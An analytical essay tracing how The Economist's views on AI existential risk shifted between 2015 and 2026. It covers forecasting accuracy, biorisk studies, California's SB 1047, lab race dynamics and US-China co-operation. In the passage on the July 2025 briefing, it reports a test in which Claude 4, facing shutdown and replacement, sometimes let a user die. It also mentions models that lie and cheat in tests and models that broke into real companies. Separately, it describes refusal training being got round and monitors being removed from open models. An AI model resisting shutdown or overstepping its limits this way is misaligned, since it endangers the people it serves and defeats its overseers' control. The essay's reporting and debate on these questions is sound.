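The forecasters gave their answers between June and October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute stopped accepting revisions a month before ChatGPT appeared. In September 2025 the institute checked the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3%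 chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts.

This undermines the leader's confidence in outside forecasters on AI, but it does not vindicate the experts' fears. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and nuclear weapons. The institute also found practically no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts were and their views on long-run risk.

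In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Economist reported in its July 2025 briefing, *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety*, that the median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* records that the experts had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on this test.

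Language models' skill at fixing experiments did not clearly help beginners to carry them out. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts collected beforehand. The median superforecaster expected 16% of the group with AI to succeed, and the median virologist expected 40%.

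In this case the experts overstated what AI would do in their own field, as The Economist had argued. But the models dated from the summer of 2025, and the samples of forecasters were small. The leader's rule holds only in some cases, so it is a poor reason to set aside the experts' figure on extinction.

### From OpenAI's boardroom to California

The Economist's later 2023 leaders did not build on the passage about treaties. In September, *How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* (2023) focused on the benefits and listed extinction among the "dystopian scenarios" that "some observers" fret about. Bownds (2023), in *AI, a boon for science and a disaster for creatives*, reproduces a passage in which the magazine welcomes hopes for faster discovery as "a useful counterbalance" to fears of mass unemployment and killer robots.

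In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, and a staff revolt all but forced his return within five days. The board's formal duty was to humanity, not investors. The Economist argued in *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI* (2023) that relying solely on corporate structures to police AI was "folly", because staff and money would move to another firm. It wanted the government to set the boundaries. This was an advance on its 2015 leader, which discussed scrutiny at length but said little about who would impose it.

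In August 2024 California's legislature was close to setting such boundaries, and The Economist opposed them. The bill, SB 1047, would have required the makers of large AI models to follow safety protocols and build in a "kill switch" to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500m. An unsigned opinion piece, *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good* (August 2024), praised its protection of whistleblowers but said the bill rested mostly on "a quasi-religious belief" in large-scale catastrophe. The magazine urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. That month the Los Angeles Times called it an important first step. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29th (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

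The Economist's objection to the bill's vague wording was consistent with its earlier positions, but its scorn for the bill's purpose is harder to reconcile with them. It had recommended an off-switch in 2015 and had said in 2023 that the worst scenarios should not be dismissed. It argued that nobody could easily make a biological weapon because the tools and materials are "tightly controlled", but less than a year later its July 2025 briefing described modified DNA as "a mail-order product". The Active Site trial suggests that the magazine was closer to the truth about the models of the time than its reasoning justified, since the novices had all the materials they needed and most of them still failed.

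### Compared with 2015

The Economist's account of the danger changed most. By April 2023 it had accepted that a machine could do enormous harm without malice, and it reported a probability where it had earlier said only "a very long way off". The remedies it proposed expanded from an off-switch to inspections and possibly treaties. But it still thought the benefits extraordinary and gave present harms priority over the risk of an AI takeover.

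The Economist's worry did not grow steadily. Its August 2024 piece is closer in spirit to the Mars joke of 2016 than to the leader of April 2023. The reason given in the piece was that the mood had changed, and people now feared that AI might be less useful than technology companies had promised. The Economist took existential risk most seriously just after ChatGPT astonished people, and less seriously once progress seemed to disappoint, but neither mood is much evidence about what AI will be able to do by 2100.

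## What The Economist argued in 2025 and 2026

### Why the laboratories kept going

In July 2025 The Economist returned to existential risk, this time examining the companies building AI as closely as the machines. Its briefing *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* tried to explain why people who feared the technology were hurrying to build it. Some online copies are dated April 15th 2026, but the issue had appeared by July 28th 2025, when Arun (2025) discussed it in *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*.

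Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, put the chance that the technology would end in human extinction at 10-20%, and Yoshua Bengio, a former colleague, was at the high end of that range. Yet spending on AI was soaring, with Meta offering researchers nine-figure salaries and building a data centre that would use as much energy in a year as New Zealand. Sam Altman planned to spend $500bn in America to speed up OpenAI's work.

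According to the briefing, each laboratory thinks the others would press on if it slowed down, so it would fall behind without making anyone safer. Laboratories also tend to believe that the first to reach superintelligence will collect most of the rewards. Given both beliefs, a laboratory does better to race whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding agreement can solve it, but appeals to conscience rarely do, because the problem remains even when everyone involved is conscientious.

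The belief about rewards is the weaker one. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had matched America's leading systems at a fraction of the cost, which suggests that followers can catch up cheaply. Recursive self-improvement might change that, since a laboratory that uses its AI to build better AI could extend its lead. The briefing cited a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that by the end of 2027 the best models would in effect be able to run a laboratory's research. It acknowledged that such forecasts could be too optimistic, but noted that past forecasters had more often been too cautious, as they were about the virology test.

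The same issue's leader, "The economics of superintelligence", did not commit to a date. It considered what would happen to the economy if technology bosses were right that AI would outdo the average person at all mental work within a few years. That possibility needed thinking through even if readers did not think it likely. The 2015 leader had recommended much the same attitude, but towards machines it described as "a very long way off".

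### Four kinds of harm

The briefing relied on a paper Google DeepMind released that April for its account of how powerful AI could go wrong. Besides misalignment, the paper covered misuse, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person or group with AI's help. Mistakes are harms an AI causes because the world is too complicated for it to foresee the results of its actions. Structural risks are cases in which no one person or model is at fault, as when many energy-intensive AI systems together make climate change worse.

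On misuse, the briefing was most concerned about biology. An AI adviser could explain how to make a nuclear weapon but could not supply the plutonium, whereas the materials for a pathogen are much easier to get. Laboratories had two lines of defence:

1. After a model's initial training, human testers teach it to decline dangerous requests. This works most of the time, but skilled users had consistently found ways round it within days of a model's release.
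2. A separate AI system monitors the conversation and blocks it, or asks a person to review it, if it looks risky.

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the monitor, so the second defence protects the public only until somebody releases an open model of similar ability. According to a report card by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were making meaningful efforts to find out whether their models posed large-scale risks.

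In the briefing, The Economist argued that protection against misalignment was even less advanced. An AI needs some sense of its own goals to carry out long tasks in the real world, it said, and keeping those goals the same as the user's is "unsettlingly complicated". Ten years earlier, it had cited AI's lack of goals as a reason for calm.

The briefing cited tests in which the strongest models would "lie, cheat and steal" to achieve their goals. In one, Anthropic's researchers told Claude 4 that it would be shut down and replaced by an evil version of itself unless it let its user die by doing nothing. It reasoned through the options and sometimes let the user die. The briefing conceded that researchers usually had to prompt such behaviour deliberately, and that Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, had criticised the inferences in Anthropic's paper as overwrought. Such a test shows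 that a model can reason its way to a terrible choice, but not how often it would face that kind of choice. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of recklessness, because nobody had set out to tempt the models into attacking real companies.

The briefing described two lines of research that might help. Interpretability researchers examine a neural network's inner layers to work out why it gives the answers it does. Anthropic had used this method to detect when a model stopped working through a hard sum and started producing nonsense. Other researchers wanted "faithful" reasoning, in which the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer. That would make monitoring easier, though faithful reasoning can still rest on a mistaken view of the model's situation. Either method might also make models slower or more expensive, and a laboratory that adopted it could then lose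 to one that did not, so competition discourages work that would make the race less dangerous.

The briefing covered the doubters' views near the end. Progress might stall if laboratories ran out of training data or investors lost patience. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the fears absurd and said of future AI systems that "we're going to be their boss". His prediction followed several pages on why nobody could yet guarantee that humans would be in charge. The briefing recommended no policy.

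### Rivalry and regulation, May to July 2026

In May 2026 The Economist applied the same logic to countries. *MAD problem* (2026), a reported article of May 9th, takes its title from mutually assured destruction, the cold-war idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would perish in it. It appeared days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet in Beijing. America and China together housed 90% of the world's frontier computing power, so a deal between them would cover most of the field. The article considered three forms of co-operation:

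| Form | What the two governments would do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Explain their plans to each other and write their own rules in parallel | Neither is bound to anything |
| Common tests | Use the same measures of dangerous behaviour but keep the results private | Neither knows whether the other's models passed |
| Verified agreement | Share results and accept inspections, or report data-centre activity to an international umpire | Each must reveal a good deal to a rival |

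Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data about a model's safety are hard to separate from data that would help a competitor build one. A government might therefore agree to run common tests but refuse to share the results.

All three forms seemed a long way off. When American experts went to Geneva for talks in 2024, China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. Chinese strategists suspected that talk of safety was a way to keep China in second place. American researchers doubted China's sincerity, and the documents that came with DeepSeek's latest model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. Ding thought governments usually act only after a disaster, as they did after Bhopal and Chernobyl.

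On June 7th another article asked "Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?" It discussed recursive self-improvement, which would leave people less time to check each new model before it helped to build the next, and would give a country that feared falling behind permanently more reason to hurry. *MAD problem* had already reported that some Americans in the technology industry expected whoever built a self-improving model first to gain an enormous strategic advantage.

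At the start of July The Economist published *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an unsigned opinion piece on what governments should do. It said that AI "has not yet caused a calamity, but it might". It described models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as extraordinarily good at hacking, and said they could become skilled at advising bioterrorists. The tone was considerably different from the magazine's scorn for California's bill in August 2024.

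It nevertheless opposed blocking access to the models. In mid-June the Trump administration put export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, then abruptly lifted them on June 30th. The Economist accused it of making up rules as it went along. The newspaper argued that a permanent block would not work, because China's best models were only months behind and anyone could download most of them. Chinese laboratories might take longer to match Mythos, but only "months, or a year at most". It also argued that a block was undesirable. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden leap in capability when the models were finally released.

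That is a good argument against hoarding finished models, but it does not work against slowing down research, because a slowdown would leave no hidden stock of better models to release. The piece did not draw this distinction, and two months later the leading laboratories were proposing a slowdown of this kind.

The Economist proposed that developers submit new models for a period of evaluation and then release them in stages, beginning with trusted institutions. It argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept and leave technical judgments to industry bodies under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*, another opinion piece that month, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar hybrid, modelled on the agency that regulates American brokers. The industry's knowledge of its own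 models is the best reason to involve it, but also the best reason to worry that it would end up controlling its overseers.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 6th Sloan (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Pacing consensus*. Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

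Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which he added that people in the industry earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

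Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade is far higher than earlier ones. Spread evenly, it is about 1% a year, more than 25 times the rate implied by the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who put extinction at 3% by 2100, or about 0.04% a year. But few people expect the risk to be spread evenly, and the estimate is one man's judgment. Hubinger chose to work on the problem, so he may be more worried than most, but he also knows more about the state of the safety work than almost anyone outside the company could. Other researchers can check his remark about the missing plan, which makes it more useful than the percentage.

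Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed within days with a 3,800-word essay, "We must pace the frontier". *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes its main requests: outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and co-ordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he also wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months.

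Amodei's rivals OpenAI and Musk's xAI soon joined him in backing the call, while Washington rejected it (Linford, 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were urging governments and others to impose restraint. The briefing of July 2025 would lead one to expect this, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and still refuse to go first.

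Altman then told the UN Security Council that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 12% or 0.1%, because "none of these levels are remotely acceptable". *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (Bryant, 2026) quotes the speech. By that standard, the dispute between experts and superforecasters hardly matters, since even the lower figure is too high. In the July 2025 briefing, Altman had been one of the optimists, assuring people they would still "play games and swim in lakes".

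### The Economist's response

The Economist responded on September 15th with an article in its International section, "Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be". In the next day's episode of its daily podcast, *The end of the world is AI?*, its AI writer, Alex Hern, discussed whether a pause was feasible. The magazine gave its own opinion only in the cover leader, on whether anyone could stop the AI arms race.

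The Economist summarised the leader in a post on September 17th, which *Economist cover* (Mark, 2026) reproduces. It argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without killing every human, that the model-makers' warnings "should be taken seriously", and that America will struggle to make AI safe while staying ahead of China. The post contains no probability, remedy or position on a pause.

A sceptic who proves that AI could not kill everyone has not ruled out that it could kill a hundred million people. The Economist had drawn a similar distinction between catastrophe and extinction in July 2023.

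The point about China rests on a real conflict between slowing down and staying ahead. Suppose America is nine months ahead and halves its pace while China keeps to its own. The lead would be gone in a year and a half, and after that American caution would no longer govern the most advanced models. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American ones, because they would then slow down too. The Economist had noted in July that some do train their models on the outputs of American ones. But a lead of months leaves only limited time for safety work unless China slows down as well.

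Amodei's essay contained the same conflict. It asked for co-ordination with authoritarian governments where possible but also urged Washington to impede China, and it is hard to invite a rival to slow down together while trying to hold it back. Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", although Chinese diplomats had previously floated the idea of a pause, according to *MAD problem*.

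### Objections to the alarm

Many commentators thought the warnings misplaced. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction by AI a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. The industry has spread the story but did not invent it. Turing discussed the loss of control to machines in 1951 and Wiener did in 1960, before there was an AI industry to promote.

The charge of self-interest is stronger when applied to the remedies, because a slowdown that preserved the companies' current positions would suit the leaders. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took the warning seriously but cautioned against using it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspected the executives' motives but still thought that dismissing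 the danger could be catastrophic. This approach seems right. Suspicion of the companies is a reason to have outsiders write the rules, but a poor reason to ignore Coxon, who gave up his job, or Pachocki, who was asking his own employer to slow down along with everyone else.

Other critics accepted that AI would do grave harm but denied that it would wipe out humanity. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, found the technology's problems widespread and multiplying, though none involved "a digital demon that kills us all". In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separated AI safety from AI doom, a distinction that lets people support safety engineering without believing predictions of doom. These writers are closer to The Economist's leader than their headlines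 suggest, because the leader warned of a catastrophe short of extinction.

Ferguson objected to how quickly the consensus formed. He thought that once everyone starts talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision falls to zero. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compared the mood to that of the pandemic. People do make bad rules in a hurry, and the muddle over Fable in June is a recent example. But Ferguson objected more to the response than to the worry, since he also expected AI to help bring about the next financial crisis and the next pandemic.

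### The condition for treaties

In its leader of April 2023, The Economist had made treaties conditional on "plausible evidence" of existential risk. In its September summary, it does not say that any has emerged. Taking a warning seriously means accepting that it may be true, which does not require finding the evidence for it plausible. A catastrophe that spares most people also need not be existential, because humanity could recover from it.

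A reader could still argue that the condition has been met. Senior scientists at two leading laboratories have said that the safety problem is unsolved, and models have broken into real companies' systems while pursuing a task. But the break-ins did limited damage, and the models had instructions to hack something. The 2023 test is too vague to settle the question.

The Economist's view of the main obstacle has changed, though. In 2023 evidence was supposed to come first and diplomacy afterwards. In the May and September articles of 2026, the hard part is getting rivals to agree, and better evidence helps only if both governments believe it. Smith therefore wanted to see China "properly scared". Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to talk about. Such talks would amount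 to the dialogue described in *MAD problem*, which falls well short of a treaty with inspectors.
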